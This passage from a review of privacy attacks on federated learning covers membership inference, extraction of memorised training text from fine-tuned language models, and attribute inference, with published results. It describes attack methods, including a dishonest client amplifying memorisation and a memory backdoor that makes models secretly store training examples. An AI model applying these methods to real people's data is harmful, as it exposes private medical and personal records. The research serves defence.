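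The models used 125,767 gene variants per plant to predict which of four colours a soybean plant's seed coat would have. The organisers split the records into five parts, gave one part to each of four clients and kept the fifth out of training. Each client had one model with no protection, one with an epsilon of 200 and one with an epsilon of 10.

Entrants in the NIST red-team event played the role of a dishonest server. They knew the training settings and could query each client's separate model, and one client helped them by revealing which records were its own. For each of 73 challenge records, they had to decide which client, if any, had trained on it. De Carvalho Bertoli puts the success rate of random guessing at about 26%.

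The winning attack trains seven simple classifiers to estimate membership from a client model's outputs. Another classifier, trained on the helpful client's records to weigh these scores, combines them with the loss. De Carvalho Bertoli could not train reliable reference models, because the entrants had at most 95 potentially useful records for any client.

De Carvalho Bertoli also compared this combined attack with a simplified version of LiRA that uses only the loss and estimates typical scores from known non-members. The comparison covered one client's model, with 13 members and 103 non-members, so a false-positive rate below 1% allows only one false positive.

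| Result | No protection | Epsilon 200 | Epsilon 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge records correct, of 73 | 39 (53.4%) | 28 (38.4%) | 18 (24.7%) |
| Members found with under 1% false positives, combined attack | 6 of 13 (46.2%) | 4 of 13 (30.8%) | None |
| Same, simplified LiRA | 12 of 13 (92.3%) | None | None |
| Members found with under 3% false positives, combined attack | 13 of 13 | 5 of 13 (38.5%) | None |
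| Same, simplified LiRA | 13 of 13 | 1 of 13 (7.7%) | None |
| Accuracy at predicting seed colour, separate simulation | About 93% | 80–85% | 16–47% |

Without protection, the client's model exposed the membership of nearly everyone in its small training set. At an epsilon of 200, the combined attack still found four or five of the 13 members, but an auditor who used only the simplified LiRA could have concluded that the model was almost safe.

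The evidence of leakage at this setting is suggestive but not strong. An entrant who guessed would get 28 or more of the 73 challenge records right only about 1.4% of the time, but the best of eight guessers would do so about 10% of the time. Four out of 13 is also compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 61%.

At an epsilon of 10 both attacks failed, but 13 members are too few to rule out a true-positive rate of up to about 20%. In the simplest form of differential privacy, an epsilon of 10 permits an AUC of up to 0.99995, so the guarantee did not ensure that the attacks would fail. They may have failed because the models had learned too little to leak much. In de Carvalho Bertoli's simulation, models with this setting were often no better at predicting seed colour than guessing, which is about 25% accurate.

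That simulation used different models from the ones under attack, so the table's accuracy and leakage figures do not describe the same model. It ran 50 rounds of federated training with 1, 5 or 20 local passes per round and divided the data evenly, which probably made the results look better. The protected and unprotected models also differed in their internal design and training method, so the noise may not explain the whole drop in attack success.

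The test conditions also favoured the attacker. The clients trained for 100 passes on small sets of records with a huge number of features, which makes a model more likely to memorise them. De Carvalho Bertoli notes that real federations usually do far fewer local passes per round. Soybean genomes are a rough substitute for human ones, and it is unclear whether the rates would be similar for medical images or text.

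The most important limit of the NIST red-team event is that entrants attacked the clients' models before the server combined them. Project slides from USENIX, a computing association, describe a design that uses federated averaging, but the attack results do not show how much of the leak would remain after averaging. Secure aggregation would have hidden the client models from these attackers.

### The averaged model under a stronger attack

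The tests on final models show that averaging over 10 or 16 clients can leave a signal that even a simple loss attack detects. They do not show how many individuals a capable attacker could identify with few mistakes. Neither Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki nor the attackers in the handwriting test had reference models. On pooled data, reference models allowed LiRA to identify many members at strict thresholds, where the loss attack identified almost none. The results so far may therefore understate the risk from a former client, which can train reference models by running its own small federation.

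The final-model tests also used photographs and handwriting, with the data divided evenly. Nasr and colleagues' hospital records are closest to the chemotherapy example. In that test, the participant judged membership correctly 62.4% of the time, but it had seen several rounds of training and already knew the membership of thousands of records.

NIST has published the soybean data, so researchers could repeat the event with the averaged model as the target. They would need to train many federated models with and without each record, compare them with models trained on pooled data, and test far more than 13 members. They could also divide the same records among clients both evenly and unevenly to find out whether a client with unusual data remains exposed after averaging.

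## Extraction experiments: when federated models reproduce training data

Extraction is mainly a concern with models that generate text. Hospitals and companies often fine-tune an existing language model, which means training it further on their own documents.

Researchers measure extraction in two ways. They can plant artificial text in the training data and check how strongly the finished model favours it. Or they can give the model the opening of a real training text and see whether it produces the rest.

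### Planted canaries and the exposure score

Suppose researchers add the sentence "The patient's access code is 4821" to one hospital's letters. After training, they rank all 10,000 four-digit codes by the probability the model gives to each. The canary's exposure is

$$\text{exposure}=\log_2 N-\log_2(\text{rank})$$

where $N$ is the number of possible codes. If the planted code ranks first, its exposure is 13.3, the highest possible. If it ranks 100th, the exposure is 6.6, and if it ranks 5,000th, the exposure is 1. Each extra point halves the number of guesses an attacker would need when trying the codes in the model's order. A code that never appeared in training gets a random rank, which gives an exposure of about 1.4 on average.

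Canaries allow a controlled experiment because the researchers know how many copies they planted and where, and the model could not have learned a random code from anything else. The score also detects memorisation too weak for the model to produce the code unprompted. But most of a clinical letter does not look like a random code, so a model may memorise ordinary sentences differently.

### Completing a real text

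In a completion test, researchers prompt the model with the start of a training text and compare its continuation with the original. Some researchers count only exact matches, while others also accept close ones.

This test resembles an attack by someone who has the first page of Maria's discharge letter and wants the second. It is less informative about an attacker who knows only her name. It also needs a control, because many letters end with the same stock phrases, which a model can complete without having trained on Maria's letter. The simplest control is to give the same prompts to the model as it was before fine-tuning.

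### A keyboard model that memorised less

In *Understanding Unintended Memorization in Federated Learning* (2020), Thakkar, Ramaswamy and colleagues at Google used canaries to compare federated and ordinary training. They trained a next-word prediction model, small enough for a phone at about 1.3 million weights, on posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The posts were divided among about 392,000 simulated users with 2,000 words each.

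The researchers planted 90 canaries, each made of five random words, such as "dns scoring investigate compact auto". Each canary went to between 4 and 103 users and appeared between 13 and 24,500 times in total. The researchers gave the model a canary's first word and ran two tests. The first checked whether the model ranked the true ending above 2 million random ones, which corresponds to an exposure of about 21. This is a weak standard for extraction, because there are $10^{16}$ possible endings and billions could still rank higher. The second searched for the model's most likely ending, which an attacker could do without knowing the canary.

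The ranges in the table cover four batch sizes for each method.

| Training method | Order of the data | Canaries that beat 2 million random endings, of 90 | Canaries extracted, of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Shuffled | 52–54 | 42–45 |
| Ordinary training | Grouped by user | 37–51 | 19–39 |
| Federated averaging | Shuffled among users | 65–69 | 56–58 |
| Federated averaging | Grouped by user | 19–26 | 0–2 |

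All the models predicted the next word about equally well, so the federated models did not leak less simply because they had learned less.

When the researchers shuffled all the posts and assigned them to artificial users, models trained with federated averaging memorised more canaries than models trained the ordinary way. Grouping the data by user reduced memorisation under both methods, and far more under federated averaging.

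A rough calculation shows why grouping could matter so much. Suppose eight users have only one canary in their data, repeated about 2,000 times in total. With shuffled data, a round of 5,000 users includes about 25 copies, each held by a different user, so every round pushes the model towards the canary. With grouped data, one of the eight users is selected only about once every ten rounds. That user's copy of the model soon learns the canary, so the remaining repetitions add little, and the server averages the result with 4,999 other updates. The model can then forget the canary during the several rounds before another of the eight users is selected.

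The grouped federated model memorised canaries only when they were very common. The rarest type to pass the ranking test appeared about 200 times across some 78 users, and the rarest type that the researchers could extract had replaced every post of about 78 users. A password that one person typed a few times should be much safer than these canaries in a model of this kind.

Limiting the size of each user's update lowered the number of canaries that passed the ranking test from 26 to 11, and the number of extracted canaries from two to zero. Adding the noise needed for differential privacy left these counts almost unchanged, at 12 and zero, so the limit accounted for most of the reduction in this experiment.

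These results are encouraging for phones but may not apply to hospitals. A hospital that takes part in every round gives the model little time to forget its data, and in a federation of ten participants it contributes perhaps a tenth of every average.

### Clinical notes in larger language models

Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues tested a setup closer to a hospital federation in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*. Three clients fine-tuned language models with 1 to 7 billion weights. Each client had a different set of medical questions and answers, to which the researchers added real clinical notes from a collection of 1,304 notes about 296 patients. They included 30% of the notes ten times, because medical files often repeat the same information.

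After five rounds of training, the researchers prompted each model with between 10 and 500 tokens of a note and compared the next 50 tokens it generated with the original text. They counted exact matches and also close ones, which they identified with a standard measure of overlapping word sequences. Before fine-tuning, the models had completed fewer than 0.06% of the passages exactly, so later successes came almost entirely from training on the notes.

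For three of the four models, federated training produced less memorisation than training on pooled data. The exception, Llama 2 7B, memorised slightly more. Lower accuracy does not explain the reduction, because the federated models trained in the usual way scored between 0.9 points lower and 5.3 points higher on medical exam questions than their pooled counterparts.

However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of federation, because each client had its own learning rate, while pooled training used a single rate.

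Even where federation reduced memorisation, the researchers describe what remained as alarmingly high when they retrained all the weights. Notes included ten times were much more exposed than notes included once, and longer prompts recovered more text. After pooled training, Llama 3.2 3B closely reproduced 62% of the passages from repeated notes, compared with 4% of those from notes included once. A patient whose history a hospital copies from one letter to the next may therefore be at much greater risk than a patient with a single short note.

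### Ordinary text, and other clients' text

The experiments described so far tested whether a particular planted text could be recovered. In *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Udsa, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues instead looked for any overlap between the model's output and ordinary training data. They considered a client that prompts the model with the openings of its own documents, hoping it will continue with text from another client.

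Three clients fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with about 3 billion weights, on 27,000 examples each. The researchers then prompted the model with the first 30 tokens of each of 4,000 texts per client. A plagiarism detector compared each output with training texts from the same client and from the others to find copied passages, paraphrases and shared ideas.

The middle columns of the table give the share of prompts whose output matched any client's text. The last two columns give the share that matched the prompting client's own text and the average share that matched a single other client's text.

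| Task | Pooled training, any match | Federated training, any match | Federated, own text | Federated, one other client's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing titles for scientific abstracts | 0.56% | 0.43% | 0.34% | 0.05% |
| Answering patients' questions | 3.42% | 3.99% | 1.53% | 1.45% |
| Answering biomedical research questions | 2.15% | 2.92% | 1.45% | 0.81% |
| Classifying sentences | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

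Federated training had a lower rate than pooled training for the titles but a higher rate for both kinds of question. A second model, Llama 3.2 3B, showed the same pattern. The zeros for classification mean little, because the model usually answered with one or two tokens and the detector ignored matches under 50 characters.

A prompt was more likely to produce text resembling its own client's data than text resembling any one other client's. For patients' questions, however, the rate for one other client was nearly as high as the rate for the prompt's own client, so with two partners, most of the matches were to other clients' data. That share could be larger in a federation of ten hospitals.

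It is doubtful that these matches expose anyone. Around four fifths were paraphrases that the detector identified with low confidence. Across both models and the three tasks with longer answers, exact copying occurred for 14 of 72,000 prompts after federated training and 20 of 72,000 after pooled training. One published example of exact copying is a list of common complaints, including high blood pressure and high cholesterol. Many patients' files contain such a phrase, and a model could easily produce it without having trained on any of them.

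The researchers did not run the same test on the models before fine-tuning, so we don't know how many of the matches would have appeared anyway. The effect of prompt length also casts doubt on whether the matches came from memorization. In Bossy and colleagues' experiment, a longer prompt made it easier to recover a particular note, as expected if the model had stored it. Here, lengthening the prompt from 10 to 100 tokens lowered the rate of matches with another client's research answers from 1.38% to 0.43%. A short prompt constrains the output less, so the model can produce generic text that may resemble a training text by chance.

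The choice of federated method made a larger difference than federation itself. FedProx is a variant of federated averaging that penalises each client's copy for moving far from the shared model. With Llama 3.2 3B, it raised the rate of matches with a client's own research answers from 2.2% to 14.1%, while performance on the task barely changed. The researchers do not explain this increase, although the penalty might be expected to reduce memorisation. A test on a model trained by one federated method may therefore be a poor guide to memorisation in a model trained by another.

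### Emails that each client used once

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) also tested ordinary text in *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?*, but checked whether the model reproduced each document's actual ending. Four clients fine-tuned Llama models on emails from the energy company Enron, using each email in only one of 60 rounds. After each round, the researchers gave the new shared model the first 80% of each of 100 emails the clients had just trained on, and compared the ending it generated with the real one. The table shows how often the two were almost identical, with a similarity score above 0.95 out of 1.

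| Rounds | 1 billion weights | 3 billion | 8 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 31–40 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 51–60 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 2.0% |

Larger models generally reproduced more, although the largest belongs to an older generation of Llama, so size is not the only difference between them.

Each test used emails that the clients had just trained on, so the figures measure leakage when it is highest. Only the figures from the last few rounds are much use for judging the final model, and even these may overstate the risk to emails from round 5, which the model may have partly forgotten over the next 55 rounds. The rise over time is also hard to interpret. The clients never reused an email, so repeated training on the same email cannot explain it. The model may have become better at predicting Enron emails in general, or it may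 have trained on the same signatures and forwarded passages several times in different emails.

Such repetition is common in this dataset. Rashid, Dasu and colleagues picked out 125 sensitive passages from Enron emails for their own study, and more than half appeared at least twice. A model trained on each file only once may therefore still see the same secret more than once.

Guo and colleagues also counted personal details, such as names, phone numbers and email addresses, in the 30% of endings that the model reproduced best. After the last round, the model with 8 billion weights got 44 of 118 details right, or 37%. After only three rounds, it got 14 of 84 right, or 17%. These percentages cover only the most successful cases, so they don't represent a typical email, and some of the details may have been guessable from the part of the email in the prompt.

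In a harder test, the attacker gave the model no text and let it write 30 documents. About a tenth of these were more than 90% similar to a training email. An attacker would still have to work out which documents closely matched real emails.

The study shows that federated models can reproduce training text. It did not include comparable models trained on pooled emails, so it does not show whether federation made reproduction more or less likely.

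### Does rare text explain the disagreement?

Udsa and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Thakkar and colleagues because the studies used different kinds of text. A canary is unlike everything else in the data, so a model can reproduce it only by memorising it, and federated training may weaken that memorisation. Ordinary sentences resemble many others, so the model may learn to produce them from several clients' data at once.

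Bossy and colleagues' results fit this explanation fairly well. Their clinical notes were real but stood out among exam questions and research summaries, and federation reduced memorisation of the notes in most models.

Memorisation depends on how text is distributed among clients as well as on how unusual it is. Thakkar and colleagues used the same canaries throughout, but federated averaging increased memorisation when copies of a canary were scattered among users and sharply reduced it when a few users held them all.

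The studies also differ in nearly everything else:

| | Thakkar and colleagues | Bossy and colleagues | Udsa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 1.3 million weights | 1–7 billion | About 3 billion |
| Clients | About 392,000 | 3 | 3 |
| Text tested | Random words | Planted clinical notes | Ordinary training text |
| What counts as success | Recovering the canary | Recovering the note's next 50 tokens | Resembling any training text |
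| Effect of federation | Large reduction | Reduction in three of four models | No consistent effect |

The last measure is probably the most important difference between the two studies with three clients. A count dominated by loose paraphrases could stay the same even if federation halved the number of texts the model could reproduce exactly. The 14 and 20 exact copies are too few to settle the matter.

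Researchers could test the explanation directly by planting canaries among ordinary documents, then training one model on the pooled data and another by federated averaging. They would measure how much of each kind of text the two models memorised, using a third model trained on neither kind as a control. Until someone does this, the safest conclusion is that federation can greatly reduce memorisation of rare text when there are very many clients, but a federation of a few hospitals should not count on the same benefit.

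### Training fewer weights

Bossy and colleagues' main finding concerns low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a popular way to make fine-tuning cheaper. A layer of a language model stores its weights in a large table, $W$. LoRA leaves this table as it is and adds a correction made by multiplying two narrow tables:

$$W_{\text{new}}=W+BA$$

Training changes only $B$ and $A$. For example, a 3,000 × 3,000 table holds 9 million weights. With a rank of 16, $B$ is 3,000 × 16 and $A$ is 16 × 3,000, so LoRA trains only 96,000 numbers, about 1% as many. Clients therefore send much less to the server in each round.

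In the federated experiments, LoRA reduced memorisation by up to a factor of ten compared with retraining all the weights. The benefit was large for Llama 2 7B and smaller for Mistral 7B, a model of similar size. Accuracy fell by at most 1.8 percentage points, and Mistral's rose by 0.6.

A higher rank lets training change the model more freely and gives the model more room to store individual notes. The next table shows results for Llama 3.2 3B trained on pooled data. Before fine-tuning, the model answered about 43% of the medical questions correctly.

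| Rank | Exact matches, notes included once | Exact matches, notes included ten times | Close matches, notes included once | Close matches, notes included ten times | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03% | 0% | 1.3% | 2.0% | 50.9% |
| 16 | 0.05% | 0.3% | 1.7% | 6.2% | 51.2% |
| 64 | 0.3% | 21.1% | 2.6% | 37.9% | 51.1% |
| 128 | 0.4% | 37.4% | 3.1% | 51.1% | 51.0% |
| 256 | 0.6% | 49.0% | 3.5% | 58.1% | 54.2% |
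| 1,024 | 0.6% | 49.8% | 4.1% | 62.3% | 53.0% |

Between ranks 4 and 128, accuracy hardly changed, while exact matches with repeated notes rose from none to more than a third. A developer could therefore choose the lower rank and lose almost no accuracy. Raising the rank to 256 added about three points of accuracy, but the model then reproduced nearly half of the repeated passages word for word.

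A low rank alone is not enough to prevent considerable memorisation. In other pooled runs of the same model, with LoRA's default rank of 16 but different training settings, the rate of close matches with repeated notes was 29% to 42%, compared with 6.2% in the table. Bossy and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly chosen learning rate can cause considerable memorisation even with LoRA. LoRA's benefit also varied with the data. For a 70-billion-weight model trained on pooled text, it lowered the memorisation score from 0.55 to 0.17 on legal documents but only from 0.55 to 0.50 on financial ones.

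Guo and colleagues are less optimistic. In their federated test, LoRA with a rank of 32 kept the two smallest models from reproducing emails, but these models also learned much less about the emails in general. The largest model began to leak soon after training started. They measured learning by training loss, which often improves just because a model memorises, but the clients used each email only once, so a model's error on an email mostly reflected what it had learned from earlier ones. The poor loss therefore suggests that the two smallest models did learn less that applied to other emails.

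The two studies trained their models on different tasks, which may explain why their results disagree. Pretraining already covers a good deal of medical material, so answering exam questions may require only small changes to a model, while learning how one company's staff write to each other may require larger ones. LoRA might therefore reduce performance more than the exam results suggest when a hospital wants a model to imitate its own letters.

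No settled theory explains why LoRA reduces memorisation, and it doesn't guarantee privacy for any particular patient. But it takes little compute, many developers already use it, and it reduced memorisation more than federation did in the clinical experiment.

### Earlier versions can reveal more than the final model

A former client may have kept earlier versions of the shared model. In the 2026 study *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering*, Rashid, Dasu and colleagues tested whether these snapshots reveal more than the final model. They simulated 100 clients, with a random 20 taking part in each of 700 rounds, and planted 200 canaries that looked like phone numbers, card numbers, emails and addresses.

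The canaries' average exposure was highest after rounds that included the clients holding them. It fell between those rounds and kept falling after the clients last took part, around round 650. The researchers also recovered more canaries by prompting snapshots from the clients' rounds than by prompting the final model. Part of this advantage may come from having many models to try instead of one, and the researchers assumed that the attacker knew which rounds to examine.

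A membership test gave only weak support for the same conclusion. Using BERT, an older language model, the researchers correctly flagged 69 of 200 canaries with the snapshots but also wrongly flagged 62 of 200 decoys. With the final model, they flagged 49 canaries and 67 decoys, so the attack was more likely to flag a decoy than a real canary.

The snapshots leaked more because the affected clients took part in only some rounds. In Bossy and colleagues' experiment, all three clients took part in every round and memorisation rose with each one, so the final model leaked the most. Federations of hospitals usually resemble this second case. Old snapshots become more useful to an attacker when a hospital leaves early and the final model has had time to forget that hospital's records.

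Comparing two snapshots of a model can reveal more than either one alone. If a phrase becomes much more probable from one round to the next, a client probably trained on it in between. Guo and colleagues used this to improve their completion attack on the model with 8 billion weights by about 13%. An outside user who receives only the final model can't make this comparison, so tests on the final model tend to understate what a former client could extract. Deleting old versions helps only if every client does it.

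### Participants who increase memorisation on purpose

All the results above assume that everyone follows the training procedure. Rashid and colleagues showed that one dishonest client, without help from the server, can alter the updates it sends so that the shared model retains more of other clients' sensitive text. Secure aggregation does not prevent this, because it hides the altered update along with all the others.

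A compromised server can also attack clients through the training software it supplies. Luzon, Amit and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks*, showed that such a server could distribute code that makes a client's model secretly store training examples while its accuracy stays normal. The attack takes the data from the model that the client returns, so it does not measure what the final shared model reveals. But hospitals have a reason to inspect training code before they run it, since good accuracy does not show that the code is safe.

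## Attribute inference: guessing a hidden fact about a person

A model that outputs only a prediction cannot reproduce text, but it can still help someone infer a missing fact about a person. In the chemotherapy example, the insurer knows everything in Maria's record except whether she carries the gene variant.

### The attack step by step

1. The insurer fills in Maria's record twice, once with the variant and once without it.
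2. It runs both versions through the model and notes the probability that each gives to her actual outcome.
3. It multiplies each probability by the share of people who have that value.
4. It picks the value with the higher result.

In symbols, the guess is

$$\hat v=\arg\max_{v}\;\Pr[v]\times\Pr[\,y\mid x,v\,]$$

where $x$ is what the attacker knows, $y$ is the known outcome and $v$ is a possible value of the hidden attribute. The model supplies the second factor.

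Suppose 20% of people carry the variant, and the model gives Maria's outcome a probability of 0.90 with it and 0.30 without it. Multiplying each probability by the share of people in that group gives 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.18 for carriers and 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24 for non-carriers. The insurer's best guess is therefore that she is not a carrier, even though her outcome is three times as likely for a carrier. Still, the chance that she is a carrier has risen from 20% to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.24), or 43%. If her family history had already put the chance at 50%, it would now be 75%.

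Yeom and colleagues proposed a variant that uses membership inference. The attacker tests each completed version of the record for membership and picks the most common value among the versions that pass. This variant targets memorisation directly, since only the true version was in the training data.

### The warfarin study

The procedure comes largely from *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014), which called it model inversion. The researchers studied warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients and depends partly on two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. They trained a linear model on the records of 2,644 patients to predict the dose, and held out another 853 patients.

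The attacker knew a patient's actual dose, some background facts, how common each value of each attribute was, and how large the model's errors tended to be. If several attributes were unknown, the attacker scored every possible way to complete the patient's record and added up the scores for each version of the gene.

Given all the background facts except the genes, the attack guessed VKORC1 correctly for 58% of the training patients, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common version. For CYP2C9, the attack was no more accurate than always guessing the most common version, which was right 75% of the time. A model trained specifically to predict CYP2C9 didn't beat 75% either, so the attack probably failed because the other data reveal little about this gene.

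The attack on VKORC1 was about 3 percentage points more accurate for patients in the training data than for patients left out of it. Fredrikson and colleagues still found a gap over 100 rounds of cross-validation, but these rounds reused the same patients and so were not independent tests. About 19 of the 22 points by which the attack beat the simple guess therefore applied equally to people whose records the model had never used.

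### What an attacker could guess without the model

The dosing model may add even less than those 19 points. Statisticians have long filled gaps in survey data by imputation, which predicts a person's missing value from their known ones using patterns in other people's records. In the warfarin study, a model trained specifically to predict VKORC1 was about 5 points more accurate than the attack. An attacker with enough similar records could train such a model instead of using the dosing model.

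Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, argued that this explains most reported successes. They trained one neural network on 50,000 US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $90,000 a year, and another on 50,000 Texas hospital records to predict which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. The table shows how often each method guessed the hidden attribute correctly.

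| Method | Census, gender | Census, race | Hospital, gender | Hospital, ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always naming the most common value | 52% | 78% | 62% | 72% |
| Imputation, without the model | 59% | 82% | 66% | 72% |
| Model's confidence alone | 63% | 6% | 62% | 64% |
| Model's confidence weighted by imputation | 64% | 83% | 68% | 74% |

The third method skips the weighting step and picks whichever value makes the model most confident in the known outcome. It guessed race correctly only 6% of the time, apparently because it kept choosing rare values. The weighted attack was the best of the four but beat imputation by only 1 to 5 points.

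Average accuracy can miss the most harmful guesses, so Jayaraman and Evans also asked whether an attacker could pick out people with a particular minority value. The attacker ranked 10,000 hospital patients by how likely they were to be Hispanic, and the researchers checked the top 100. This time they varied how many other patients' records the attacker had. About 28% of all patients were Hispanic.

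| Records the attacker had | Imputation | Imputation plus the model's outputs | Imputation plus the model's internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

The attack in the last column needs white-box access. The attacker uses its own records to find the ten neurons whose activity correlates most with being Hispanic, then scores each patient by how active those neurons are.

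Access to the model doubled the attacker's success rate with 50 records but added almost nothing with 5,000. An outsider who holds the weights but has few records may gain the most from this attack, while a hospital with thousands of similar patients could learn nearly as much from its own files. The gain also depends on the quality of the imputation, which was erratic with little data. When the target was Asian people in the census data, imputation was right 55% of the time with 50 records but 25% with 500. A better imputation method might reduce this gain.

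One reply is that the model still exposes some people whom imputation would miss. Jayaraman and Evans found an average of 76 hospital patients whom imputation rated as unlikely to be Hispanic but the white-box attack rated as very likely. About 39 of them were Hispanic. When the researchers retrained the model without those 39 patients' records, about 23 were still exposed, so their exposure did not depend on their own records. The other 15 or so may have been exposed through memorisation, but chance variation between training runs could also explain the change, since 11 patients who had not been exposed before were exposed after retraining.

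### A test that separates correlation from memorisation

Three measurements can divide an attack's success into its sources. The figures here are invented:

| What the attacker uses | Whom the attacker targets | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Population data only | Anyone | 60% |
| Population data and the model | People outside the training data | 70% |
| Population data and the model | People in the training data | 74% |

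The attacker could have reached 60% without the model. The next ten points come from patterns the model learned about the population, which also apply to people whose records were not in the training data. Only the last four points come from memorisation.

This test requires that the people inside and outside the training data come from the same population, ideally by random assignment. The imputation must also be as good as the attacker's data allow, or the test will wrongly attribute to the model patterns the attacker already had. Detecting a gap between 70% and 74% four times out of five takes about 2,000 people in each group.

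As with membership inference, a small average gap can hide serious exposure for some members. A four-point gap could mean that the attacker guesses correctly every time for about 13% of members and still only 70% of the time for the rest.

Yeom and colleagues proved that the success of membership inference limits this gap. If no attack can tell members from non-members, the four points must disappear, but the ten points can remain because they don't depend on who was in the training data.

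Jayaraman and Evans tested models trained with differential privacy at an epsilon of 1 and found that the attack was almost equally accurate for members and non-members. In the top 100 of the hospital test, the white-box attack was right for 49% of members and 48% of non-members. In the census test, the figures were 88% and 89%. They conclude that being in the training data does not affect a person's vulnerability to the attack. But differential privacy limits the gap between members and non-members, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary models. The 3-point gap in the warfarin study suggests that ordinary models can leak a little more about patients in their training data than about other patients.

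### Attacking one client's model in a federation

The studies above used pooled data. In *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks*, Diana, Marfoq and colleagues (2024) attacked federated models that predict a number, such as a person's income or medical bill. Their attacker tries each value of the hidden attribute and picks the one that brings the prediction closest to the known outcome, ignoring how common each value is.

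For a linear model and an attribute with two values, they proved that

$$\text{attack accuracy}\;\ge\;1-\frac{4E}{\theta^2}$$

Here $E$ is the model's mean squared error on the client's records, and $\theta$ is how much the hidden attribute changes the prediction. The attacker guesses wrong about a person only if the model's prediction for the true record is off by at least $\theta/2$, so the squared error is at least $\theta^2/4$. If that happened for too many people, the mean squared error would exceed $E$.

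Suppose smoking adds $20,000 to the predicted medical bill and the model's typical error is $5,000. Then $E$ is 25 million and $\theta^2$ is 400 million, so the attack is right for at least 75% of people. With a typical error of $10,000, this lower bound drops to 0%.

The attacker wants the model with the smallest error on one client's records, which is a model trained on those records alone until it overfits them. The shared model has to fit every client's records, so its error on any one client's records is usually larger.

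A dishonest server can obtain something close to the client's own best model. Instead of the average, it repeatedly sends the client a slightly adjusted version of the client's last model, so the client unknowingly trains alone. Diana and colleagues tested this on Louisiana census data divided among ten clients. The attack guessed people's gender correctly 75% of the time using the last model each client returned in normal training, and 94% of the time after 50 manipulated rounds, the same as with the client's own best model. In a federation of 51 clients covering the United States, accuracy rose from 56% to 78%.

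The 94% figure depends heavily on how the researchers divided the data. At half of the clients, most men had incomes above the median and most women did not, while the other clients had the opposite pattern. By the published procedure, 90% of each client's records followed its pattern, so anyone who knew the pattern could have guessed gender from income alone with 90% accuracy. The attack may therefore have learned mainly how income and gender were related at each client, rather than anything about individuals. This is another kind of leak, which reveals information about the client's population, and averaging should weaken it when clients have opposite patterns.

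An attacker who has only the final shared model can't use the stronger attack, which targets a client's own best model. When four clients held randomly drawn census records, attacking the shared model was up to 30 points less accurate. The attacker can still exploit correlations that hold across all the clients.

A federation of two is an exception, because one client can calculate the other's last model. If the two models count equally in the average, a weight in the final model is 0.50, and the attacking client sent 0.40, then the partner must have sent 0.60. The same subtraction works for every weight, and secure aggregation does not prevent it. In a federation of ten hospitals, subtraction reveals only the average of the other nine models.

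Diana and colleagues compared their attack with other attacks rather than with imputation, so their accuracies do not show how much access to the models improved the guesses. One result suggests that much of the accuracy came from correlations in the data. On a set of medical bills, the attack guessed whether people smoked with 96% accuracy, and with about 94% accuracy when the client trained with differential privacy for single records at an epsilon of 1.

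### Tests on a health-records model

In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested EHRMamba2, a foundation model that can generate the rest of a patient's record. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data so that others can adapt it to many tasks. EHRMamba2 was trained on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of de-identified hospital records, and treats the records as sequences of codes for diagnoses, tests and medicines.

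The researchers gave the model either a patient's age or the first 10, 20 or 50 codes of the patient's record, after removing codes directly related to the sensitive condition. They generated many continuations for each patient and flagged the patient if the condition appeared in more than 30% of them. The AUC in the table measures how well the method separates patients with the condition from patients without it, not members from non-members.

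| Information given to the model | AUC, infectious disease | AUC, substance abuse | AUC, mental health | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0 |
| First 10 codes | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 63 |
| First 20 codes | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 60 |
| First 50 codes | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 387 |

The model never flagged a patient based on age alone. With 50 codes, 41% to 72% of its flags were correct, depending on the condition, although only about 5% to 7% of patients had each condition. But it found at most 11% of the patients with any of the three conditions.

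A correct guess may come from general medical correlations rather than a leak of the patient's data. In one case, the model predicted HIV after a test showed a very low count of a type of immune cell, which doctors would also regard as a warning sign. In another, the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its continuations of a record that showed little more than an emergency department visit by a 48-year-old with a history of falls. Tonekaboni and colleagues treated this as a possible leak, but heavy drinking is a common cause of falls, so correlation could explain this prediction too.

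To test whether the model had memorised a patient or learned a general pattern, they changed the patient's age and left the other codes alone. If the prediction vanished after a small change, the model had probably tied it to that patient. In the two examples they describe in detail, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the model made similar predictions for patients of similar ages, which suggests a general pattern. However, this test can miss memorisation, because an unusual sequence of codes could identify a patient even with the wrong age. Giving the model matching prompts for patients outside the training data, or retraining it without the patient, would be more informative.

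Their membership test found no significant difference between patients in the training data and others. By Yeom and colleagues' argument, this is some evidence against a large memorisation gap. However, the attack used no reference models, and a stronger attack might find a difference. The results also come from one model trained on pooled data, so they do not show what federated training would change.

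### Is a harmful correlation a privacy breach?

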